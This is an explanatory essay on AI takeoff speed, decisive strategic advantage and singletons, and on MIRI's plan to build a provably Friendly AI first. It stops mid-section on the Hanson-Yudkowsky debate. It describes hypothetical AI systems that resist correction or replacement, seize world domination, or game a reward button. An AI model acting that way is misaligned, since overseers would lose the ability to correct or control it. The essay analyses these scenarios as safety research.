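# Takeoff speed, decisive strategic advantage and the case for building a guaranteed-correct AI first

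## The build-first plan and the argument behind it

The build-first plan is a proposal in AI safety that one careful project should build the first superintelligence, a machine that surpasses human brains in general intelligence, and show in advance that its goals are correct. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the plan in the 2000s at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He founded this non-profit in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) later gave a much fuller account of the reasoning about speed and power behind the plan.

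Yudkowsky thought AI would most likely pass from roughly human ability to far beyond it so quickly that whoever got there first would hold power over everyone else. Bostrom thought this was a serious possibility. If that happens, the goals of a single machine could determine the future, so it makes sense to put most of one's effort into getting those goals right. If AI advances more evenly, the case for the plan is much weaker.

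### Takeoff, advantage and singleton

Takeoff is the transition from AI about as capable as humans to AI far more capable. Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they last. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to his book, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, had used "hard takeoff" for a transition of weeks or hours, which is not quite the same range as Bostrom's fast takeoff.

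The length of a takeoff determines who has time to react. Over decades, governments can legislate and rivals can catch up. Over months or years, Bostrom expects turbulence, with workers protesting against lost jobs, groups competing for advantage, and small groups getting opportunities they would not normally have. In a fast takeoff, news would barely spread before the process was over, so outsiders who wanted to intervene would have to do so beforehand. Bostrom grants that nothing of this size has ever happened so quickly, but he still thinks a slow takeoff is improbable. His argument starts from a simple growth equation.

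An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by AI systems that speed up the development of better AI systems. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) recounts I. J. Good's 1965 proposal that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, and would then find further improvements.

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other assets large enough to allow complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world can also be much harder than threatening to destroy it, since domination may require safety from every present and future attack.

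Whoever holds such an advantage could use it to form a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a moral code that enough people adopt and enforce on one another. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

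All these arrangements could solve global coordination problems such as arms races, which is why Bostrom thinks a good singleton might be desirable. The danger is that a singleton might also be permanent. Other states can invade a state that goes bad, take in its emigrants or overtake it, but if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization goes bad and there is nobody outside to help.

The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which several AI projects or systems stay close enough in power that none can dominate the rest. Simultaneous takeoffs don't guarantee this, because two projects can go through takeoff at the same time and still end up far apart in power. For Bostrom, the outcome depends on how close in power the projects are at the end of takeoff.

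The term "the leader" is ambiguous, because the advantage may fall to the people who made the AI or to the AI itself. If the AI does what its makers tell it, the advantage belongs to them or to whoever controls them. Bostrom illustrates this with the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers or building operators. The US military controlled the technical experts, and the government directed the military and answered to an electorate of about a tenth of the world's adults. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of the book, found it plausible that the United States could have dominated the world with its first bombs, but thought that any small group involved would have found this hard.

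If instead the AI pursues goals of its own and its makers cannot correct it, the AI holds the advantage, and it no longer matters much which country or company built it. The two cases call for different remedies. If the makers have too much power, the remedies are political, such as oversight, shared control or perhaps a treaty. Even a flawless proof that an AI obeys its owner would not protect anyone else if the owner were a tyrant. If the AI is uncontrollable, political control over its makers comes too late, and the outcome depends on the AI's goals. Yudkowsky designed his plan mainly for this second case.

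### What the Singularity Institute proposed to build

The plan was Yudkowsky's second strategy. Dai (2025) recalls in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that the first was to speed up AI as much as possible, assuming it would have good goals by default. Dai also argued against the second strategy while Yudkowsky was still pursuing it.

Yudkowsky wanted to build what he called a Friendly AI, which he defined in 2001 as AI whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. The term applied to systems that make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and to any more capable systems. Construction would start with a "seed AI", a program designed to improve itself. In the scenario he treated as the default, a single seed AI becomes superintelligent, develops nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) about as fast as the material world permits, and potentially gains "nearly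 absolute physical power over our world".

He wanted the AI to use that power as a "Transition Guide", which would develop dangerous technologies safely and guide humanity to whatever came next. One possibility was a "Sysop", a superintelligence acting as an operating system for all the matter in human space, under which nobody could kill or harm another person without that person's explicit permission. Yudkowsky did not regard this as dictatorship, arguing that humans evolved a tendency to abuse power that a designed mind need not have.

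Engineering caution was part of the reason for assuming so much power. To be safe, someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while the engineer assumes ten times as much, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. By the engineer's standard, a designer of Friendly AI should assume a hard takeoff, an AI with its own nanotechnology, and no chance to shut down a faulty first version. This led to the requirement "Get it right the first time", meaning no unrecoverable errors on the way to superhuman intelligence. But Yudkowsky also wrote that he expected an ultrarapid takeoff, apart from its use as a safety margin.

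The plan was for the institute, or something much like it, to build the AI. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) lists the steps as getting the funding, finding the people, solving the technical problems of AI and of Friendly AI, teaching the system, and setting a superintelligence in motion, "all before anyone else throws something together". A careless competitor has an easier job because it can search for components that work without understanding why they work. Cheaper computing power helps with that search but, in Yudkowsky's view, does nothing to help make an AI Friendly.

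Yudkowsky and colleagues argued in 2010 that a global treaty restricting advanced AI would be difficult to enforce because of the technology's benefits and the competitive edge it would give. By then they also described the institute as too small to do all the necessary research. They hoped to seed work elsewhere, including on brain emulation and on international cooperation to avoid an AI arms race.

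Confidence in the plan also varied inside the institute. Luke Muehlhauser, its director, wrote in MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI itself, "or at least, a functional equivalent", as the builder. Muehlhauser was less sure that MIRI should try, and noted that few people thought a non-profit research organisation had much chance of being first. The two compromised on a mission statement under which MIRI would build such an AI "as necessary".

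### What a proof would cover

The demand for proof developed gradually. In 2001 Yudkowsky told designers not to count on knowing for certain that an AI was Friendly, and to assume that the programmers would make fundamental philosophical errors. He argued that safety would have to come from an architecture that could find and repair them.

Three years later, the first item on his list of requirements was more mathematical. It was to keep "a well-specified abstract invariant in a self-modifying goal system". The goal system is the part of an AI's design that determines what it tries to bring about, and an invariant is a property that stays the same while other things change. An AI that can rewrite its own code can also rewrite its goals, perhaps by accident, so the requirement was that its goals should stay the same through every rewrite.

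Yudkowsky and colleagues then argued in 2010 that nobody can prove how an agent's dealings with the world will turn out, but that a proof might establish what an AI is trying to do, given what it knows. For example, you couldn't learn from inspecting Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but you might learn that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. A proof might also establish how an AI rewrites itself, because code runs on a computer chip, which is almost perfectly deterministic.

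Self-modification needs the stronger guarantee. An AI whose tactic fails can update its model of the world and try again, but an AI that has damaged its own goals may not want to repair them. A self-modifying AI may also need to make a million successive code changes. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, the chance of the goals surviving all of them would be (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37 percent. Raising that to 99 percent would require a failure rate of about one in a hundred million per change, which is hard to establish by testing.

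The AI's own preferences were supposed to help keep it Friendly. Gandhi would probably refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, because he does not want to kill people now. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected most goal systems to protect themselves in this way, provided that the AI could correctly foresee the results of modifying itself. They therefore saw little use in adding a conscience to an AI that wanted something else, and sought a design that preferred to be Friendly in the first place.

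An AI's goals can be stable and still be terrible. Yudkowsky's 2004 examples include an AI whose invariant is a reward button that users press when the AI pleases them. The AI goes on to fill the solar system with ever-larger records of its total reward. He thought keeping an invariant fixed was relatively straightforward in theory, and that "the hard part" was designing one that did not automatically wipe out humanity.

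Yudkowsky proposed that a machine that passed both tests should carry out the "coherent extrapolated volition" of humankind, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, in so far as those wishes agree. Under this design the makers would give away their decisive strategic advantage, because the machine would act on humanity's wishes and not specifically on theirs.

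An AI is guaranteed-correct, then, if proof, and not only testing, shows that it has the intended goals and keeps them.

### The argument as a chain

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, reports a summary he had often heard of the picture that Bostrom and Yudkowsky shared. In this picture, a single project builds a single AI, which undergoes an intelligence explosion by itself and so attains a decisive strategic advantage. Adding the plan's two conclusions about goals gives the following argument.

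1. Takeoff is fast. An AI as good as humans at designing AI starts improving itself, and copies of it spread across a large stock of cheap computing power that already exists. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, call these two mechanisms recursive self-improvement and computing overhang.
2. So a head start becomes a large gap. Rival technology projects typically run a few months to a few years apart, and a takeoff shorter than that is over before the follower's begins.
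3. So the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage. Its AI outclasses everyone at science, manufacturing, persuasion and strategy, and humans can no more negotiate with it than chimpanzees can with humans.
4. So a singleton forms. The holder of the advantage stops all others from catching up and makes its lead permanent.
5. So the singleton's goals must be right the first time. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would prevent anyone from replacing it or changing them, and this is why the plan asks for a guarantee before launch. This is the necessity claim.
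6. And if the goals are right, nothing more is needed. A singleton can block any threat to its supremacy, including a later AI with worse goals, and a superintelligent one could handle humanity's other problems too. This is the sufficiency claim.

Muehlhauser's comparison in the MIRI post shows why people who accepted all six steps cared so much about one piece of software. He likened the situation to launching a probe toward distant solar systems that will soon be out of reach forever. Nothing that happens on Earth will make any difference there unless it affects what is in the probe.

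Speed produces the single winner in steps 1 to 4, and in step 5 it also removes the time people might have to notice and fix a mistake. One of the two conclusions could therefore fail while the other holds. In a multipolar outcome, one system with correct goals would have no power to restrain the others, so building it would not be enough, but a guarantee might still be needed if a single bad system could do irreversible harm. Steps 5 and 6 also assume that the advantage ends up with the AI, or with makers whose intentions are good. Makers who kept control could have a guaranteed-correct machine and still intend something the rest of the world would hate.

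## What sets the speed of takeoff

Bostrom bases his reasoning about speed on an equation in which the rate of growth in a system's intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that people or machines put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes the equation as dI/dt = O/R and points out that Bostrom gives no units for these quantities. The equation therefore can't yield a date or a duration, but it shows how the shape of growth depends on whether O and R rise or fall as the system improves.

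Suppose the system does some of the work of improving itself. Benthall sets optimization power at O = αI + β, where αI is the system's own contribution, which grows with its intelligence, and β is that of outsiders such as a research team. If recalcitrance is a constant k, then dI/dt = (αI + β)/k, and intelligence grows exponentially. Once the system does most of the work, each doubling takes about as long as the one before. At one doubling a year, intelligence would grow about a thousandfold in ten years.

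Growth is faster than exponential if recalcitrance falls as the system improves. In a simple case, recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles (R = k/I) and the system does all the work itself (β = 0). Then dI/dt = (α/k)I². Starting from a level I₀, the solution is I(t) = I₀/(1 − αI₀t/k), which goes to infinity as t approaches k/(αI₀). Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes a year, infinitely many fit into two years. A real machine would run into physical limits and the equation would stop applying, but by then the machine might be far beyond human ability.

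Recalcitrance can also rise. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, as optimization power does, the two cancel and growth becomes linear. Benthall thinks this plausible because a system would make the easy improvements first. He applies the idea to prediction, which he considers central to intelligence. A system's calculations can't be better than perfectly accurate, its hardware limits its speed, and it has to interact with the outside world to get better data. He concludes that a system rewriting its own software would not cause an intelligence explosion. But these limits only show that growth must stop somewhere, and if they are well above human level, they leave plenty of room for a takeoff.

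### Why Bostrom expected a fast or moderate takeoff

Bostrom expected optimization power to rise around human level and recalcitrance to hold steady or fall. *Superintelligence 6* lists his reasons for thinking recalcitrance might be low. Researchers might have everything ready except a single insight. A machine that could read well might quickly absorb the contents of the internet. A project could also buy far more hardware without having to invent anything. He contrasts this with attempts to make whole organisations smarter, where vast effort makes the world only a couple of percent more productive each year.

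Optimization power would rise at first because human-level AI would attract money and talent. It would rise faster after what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point after which the system's own actions account for most of its improvement. From then on, a smarter system applies more optimization power, which makes it smarter still. Bostrom thought this increase could produce a fast or moderate takeoff even if recalcitrance did not fall, though he did not rule out a slow one.

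The argument is weakest for the period before the crossover. *Superintelligence 6* illustrates this with Google. If Google made its search engine 10 percent faster, and its employees spent half a percent of their working hours searching, they would save 0.05 percent of their time. The company's next improvement would come only 1.0005 times as fast. To get a strong feedback loop, a project has to produce most of what it needs for its own progress, and Bostrom doesn't estimate how much effort reaching that point would take. More funding alone may not be enough. Rich countries sharply increased funding for renewable energy research around 1980, but *Superintelligence 6* reports surprisingly little apparent effect on measures of technical progress.

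Some readers of the book also asked why a project would reach human level without having already used cheap text and hardware. Developers have since used both on a huge scale. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI progress has relied heavily on internet data, and that AI companies are spending a larger share of US output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Neither text nor hardware therefore looks like an unused resource that could produce a sudden jump at human level, so the case for a fast takeoff now depends mostly on the feedback loop.

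### Returns to research effort

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to state the feedback question more exactly by asking how much further improvement an AI gets when it reinvests an improvement in its own design. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The key number was k, the average number of neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

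The reactor also shows that the speed of growth depends on how quickly returns arrive, as well as on their size. Its k was 1.0006, and its output doubled only every two minutes because the reaction depended on a small fraction of neutrons that emerge after a delay. With the same k and no delay, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that can improve itself by changing its software is like the reactor without the delay, since it needn't wait for anyone to build a chip factory, though Yudkowsky warned that he was not arguing by analogy.

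Economists and AI researchers now discuss takeoff speed in terms of the returns to research effort, or r. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, use the growth equation dA/dt = A^(1−β)E^λ, where A is the quality of AI software and E is the effective amount of research labour. λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra labour, and β measures how much harder further improvements become as the software gets better. Once AI systems do all the research, better software means more or better researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and r is defined as λ/β.

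This gives the same three outcomes as Bostrom's equation. When r equals 1, software improves at a steady percentage rate, as it does with constant recalcitrance. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and in theory the software's level becomes infinite in finite time. When r is below 1, progress slows. Yudkowsky's k has a different threshold, since a k above 1 gives ordinary exponential growth.

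Chan and colleagues take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages across the subfields are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these averages, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. By recent estimates, the current doubling time is roughly 4.5 months, counting software improvements alone. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

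That is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale, at least to begin with. By the same arithmetic, infinitely many further doublings would fit into about two more months, which is one reason not to trust the equation too far. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down in the limit, and that researchers have only checked them against growth of a few percent a year. They also accept that r must eventually drop below 1, though nobody knows how much progress is possible before it does.

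The estimates of r are also imprecise. The 90 percent intervals for the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of them include values below 1, at which progress fades. The historical data come from years when computing power was also growing quickly, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger machines. The average λ of 1.40 is a reason to take this possibility seriously, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, whereas one would expect some of them to duplicate each other's work. Other errors make the estimates too low. Most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training and treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones.

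### Four frictions

The parameter r is meant to account for diminishing returns. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, maintaining the same rate of progress has required more and more researchers, whom automation could supply. Chan and colleagues calculate that if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as current systems, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that such companies employ. If r is above 1, this workforce grows fast enough to more than offset the increasing difficulty of the research.

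Even millions of automated researchers would need computing power for experiments. The evidence on how much this would limit them is mixed, and the answer depends on whether experiments must grow with the largest models. If they must grow in proportion, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient software doesn't help, because it reduces the computing power needed for the experiments and for the models they inform by the same factor. But researchers can already predict a good deal about large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at it.

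Chan and colleagues consider data as well as computing power, and expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly got round this by training models on their own successful attempts. Attempts in AI research can also be checked quickly, whereas checking them in biology may require slow and expensive experiments.

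Tasks that are hard to automate could limit how much AI speeds up research. If AI did nine tenths of the research instantly and people did the last tenth at their old speed, the whole process would be only ten times faster. A theoretical model by Tom Davidson and colleagues shows that fast enough automation could still lead to explosive growth, but in that model AI improves hardware as well as software. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

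A takeoff will be slow if each round of improvement takes a long time, even if the returns are high. The largest training runs can last three months or more, so a company that had to complete a new one for every improvement could not go through a takeoff in days. Developers can instead improve an existing model repeatedly or find ways to train a new one with less computation, but it is unclear how much either method can achieve. Long training runs would slow a takeoff much as delayed neutrons slowed the growth of the chain reaction in the Chicago reactor.

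Chan and colleagues conclude that a software-driven intelligence explosion is consistent with the evidence. They also conclude that current productivity gains are still too small to start one, though newer systems are probably getting close. Their evidence supports a takeoff lasting months or years more than one lasting hours.

### Christiano's slow takeoff and Yudkowsky's reply

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the real disagreement was about what happens before superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published Yudkowsky's passage-by-passage reply, along with a conversation between them.

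Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with the usual 3 percent or so, at which doubling takes more than twenty years. He expected extremely powerful AI to arrive in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening". Bostrom would have called a transition of this length moderate rather than slow.

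The argument for a slow takeoff is that people can usually build a worse version of a machine before they build a good one. Christiano thought that a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would be almost as useful, and would give its owners almost as much economic growth and military power. The more capable AI would then arrive in a world that weaker versions had already transformed. He responded similarly to the argument that self-improvement would make takeoff fast, saying that a weaker AI would also improve itself, only more slowly.

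Yudkowsky agreed that there would be predecessors but did not think they would matter much. An almost self-sustaining nuclear reactor existed an hour before the first self-sustaining one, but it produced little power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but these were not machines that flew at a fifth of its speed. His main example was the chimpanzee, which has at least 95 percent of the brain machinery that humans have but far less than a tenth of their effect on the world.

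Christiano had anticipated this example. He argued that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for usefulness in science or industry, while AI developers will work on usefulness directly, so it should improve more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows that a small change in design can greatly increase general ability, whatever evolution was selecting for. AI developers could come across such a change before weaker systems have had time to spread through the economy.

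He also expected laws and institutions to hold weaker AI back. If regulators take months to approve a vaccine, it makes little difference whether AI designs one in a day or an hour. World output might therefore stay on its old path until an AI could get around such obstacles, and then change abruptly.

Events since 2021 have favored Christiano's view that weaker systems would be useful, at least within AI research. AI now writes most of the code at the companies that develop it, well before anyone has fully automated the work. But world output has come nowhere near doubling in the past four years, so his economic milestone has not been reached. The LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* explains how both can be true. If AI starts as a small part of the economy, it can improve steadily for years and have little effect on total output until just before it dominates.

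According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely but still gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The speed of takeoff is a separate question from the date when it starts. AI might match human researchers next year and then improve slowly, or not match them until 2050 and then improve explosively. A report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defines takeoff speed as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Bostrom measures from a later point, when AI reaches roughly human level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) also treats the speed of capability gains as a separate dispute from the date of arrival, for which forecasts then ranged from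 the next few years to 2047 and beyond.

In November 2026 several forecasters brought their dates forward, largely because of one measurement. Staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

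The estimate of the speed-up is based on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on the index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), compared with 1.4 times for all developers together. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

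METR also measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, defined as the time a skilled person would need. According to Chan and colleagues, this length doubled roughly every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the recent trend continued, by mid-2028 AI would be able to complete tasks that take people several months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that such abilities are getting harder to measure. The tasks are mostly in software, so the trend is better evidence about the automation of AI research than about AI's ability to run a factory.

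The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its dates within days of the Anthropic report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecasts when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it a 50 percent chance before 2029. In the update, all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

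They calculated from METR's figures that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even their most aggressive earlier model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November. Several of their new estimates extend recent trends without assuming that automation will speed things up further. These estimates put automated research between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so that forecast doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. The forecast for all white-collar work is more demanding, since it leaves only months between the two milestones. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

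In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, wrote that apart from the timing, Christiano's picture was very close to the one Christiano might have given in 2016. But the timing affects his old argument, because if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and soon doubled world output within a year, no four-year doubling would have come first, and the takeoff would be fast by his own definition.

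In a discussion with Kokotajlo (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of a software-only explosion in the next three years at 10 to 20 percent, while Kokotajlo put it at over 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. He did not think the evidence justified much confidence that better AI could keep getting more progress out of a fixed stock of computing power and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data. His date is later partly for this reason, since without such a feedback loop progress has to wait for more chips and data.

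### The case against an imminent explosion

In September, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam made the sceptical case to a wide audience in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises his conclusion as saying that an explosion is not imminent. Naam wrote before the METR report, which gave his opponents a new reply. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This weakens the sceptical case but doesn't refute it, because METR thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and a doubling of speed at one company doesn't show that the process can sustain itself.

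Other sceptics doubt that AI research is as easy to check as mathematics or code. Cindy Wu objected that much of the work lies in turning vague goals into measures that a system can improve on without gaming them. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answered that good measures already exist. Developers can test how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He added that advances made for one task often help with others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind current language models, to improve translation, and it also worked for images and much else.

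Patel and his collaborators also compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating synthetic text. AI researchers can do this without expertise in other subjects, so automated researchers could presumably do it too. The study covered only public datasets and initial training, so it doesn't show that the same methods would teach a model to run a company or a laboratory.

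*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence, because nobody gets good at solving problems without a source of those problems. Reed thinks that for most human activities the only source is slow and costly experience of the real world, which an AI confined to a data centre can't get. Christiano disagrees. He thinks a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have a mix of abilities that left people very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. If Reed is right, companies could automate AI research in 2027 and still need years of deployment in ordinary workplaces before they had a system better than people at everything.

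## How a head start grows or shrinks during takeoff

Whether one project can leave the others behind depends largely on how its lead time compares with the length of the takeoff. Lead time is how long a follower needs to reach the capability the leader has now. A six-month lead matters a great deal if takeoff lasts a week, but hardly at all if it lasts thirty years.

To find out what lead times are normal, Bostrom looked at six technologies that both Cold War superpowers wanted for military or symbolic reasons.

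| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
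| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

(Bostrom dates the Soviet fusion bomb to 1953, when the Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear device, but his gap of 36 months fits its first two-stage hydrogen bomb, in November 1955.)

The median gap is 20 months, but it comes from only six cases, all involving two rivals with enormous budgets and good spies. Britain built a fission bomb seven years after the United States, and China nineteen years after. Gaps were far longer in earlier history. China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years, and Europeans took about a thousand years to learn how to make porcelain.

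Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might be a closer comparison to AI, since nobody has to build a factory to copy them. Academics published two of the main ideas of public-key cryptography in 1976 and 1978. British government cryptographers had known both since the early 1970s and kept them secret, so they held a lead of several years without the outside world knowing there was a race.

Bostrom reasoned from lags of a few months to a few years between projects, and concluded that two projects are highly unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time. He thought several projects would very probably go through a slow takeoff at the same time, and that a moderate takeoff could involve either one project or several.

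Bostrom gives an example of how projects that take off together can still finish far apart. In his example, each takeoff lasts a year, and the leader starts six months before the follower. A project takes nine months to reach the crossover to self-driven improvement and another three to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore finishes in month 12, while the follower doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. Bostrom compares the projects to two cyclists on a hill, where the gap widens once the first one starts down the other side.

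### Two projects on the same growth curve

The effect of a head start depends heavily on the shape of growth. Suppose two projects follow the same curve, with the follower three months behind. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is 2^(3/6), or about 1.41, times as capable as the follower. That ratio stays the same however capable the two become.

If capability grows according to dI/dt = kI², where I is capability and k is a constant, it becomes infinite on paper in a finite time. The solution is I = 1/(km), where m is the number of months left until then. A follower who stays exactly three months behind has m + 3 months left when the leader has m, so the leader is (m + 3)/m times as capable. This ratio is 1.25 when the leader has twelve months left, 2 at three months, 4 at one month, and 31 at a tenth of a month, or about three days.

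If progress slows, the gap matters less over time. Suppose two projects start from nothing three months apart and gain the same fixed amount every month. After a year of work, the leader is 1.33 times as capable as the other project, and after five years it is only 1.05 times as capable. A three-month lead can therefore become trivial or enormous, depending mainly on whether the returns to research effort are below or above 1.

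The toy model puts no limit on growth, but real growth has to stop somewhere. If physical limits stop both projects at the same level, the follower gets there three months later and the ratio falls back to 1. The leader then has about three months to use its advantage before losing it. The model also treats capability as a single number, and nobody knows what being 31 times as capable would mean in practice. Most importantly, it assumes that neither project copies the other's ideas, hires its staff or steals its software, and that both have the same computers.

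### What shrinks a lead

Publication helps followers most, because anyone can use a published algorithm. A leader can stop publishing, but its researchers can still change jobs and take with them their knowledge of which experiments worked and which didn't. A follower can also train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model, a method called distillation, which may require only a customer account.

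Bostrom expected copying to get harder if the gap became wide enough, just as a cyclist who falls too far behind the leader loses the slipstream and has to face the wind alone. A follower may be unable to use new advances because the leader has moved to a technical platform that the follower doesn't have. Even if a rival could watch the leader closely, it might take many months to switch to a better approach.

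He also thought that AI workers would keep secrets better than human ones, since an AI project need not have disgruntled employees whom a competitor could poach or bribe. If so, staff moves will matter less as AI systems take over the research. Distillation will also matter less if the leader stops selling access to its best models, though it would then need another source of revenue.

A follower with more computing power might overtake the leader without copying anything. In the runaway model, if extra computers multiply the follower's growth constant k, the follower finishes first when the multiplier is greater than (m + 3)/m, which is also the ratio of capabilities. It would have to work just over 25 percent faster with twelve months left, but more than four times as fast with one month left. Extra computers therefore help a follower most early in the takeoff. The follower would probably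 need even more of them than these figures suggest, because computing power alone may not speed up research in proportion.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A Chinese follower is therefore unlikely to overtake an American leader through hardware, but a second American company might. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, Anthropic has commitments for computing worth $895 billion, about a fifth more than OpenAI's $750 billion.

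### Would gains stay inside one project?

All this assumes that a leading project can produce much of its own progress. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about that in a 2008 debate, which MIRI later turned into a book. Hanson, an economist who had spent nine years as an AI researcher, found it plausible that machines would eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people, but he did not believe that one small project could get there far ahead of everyone else.

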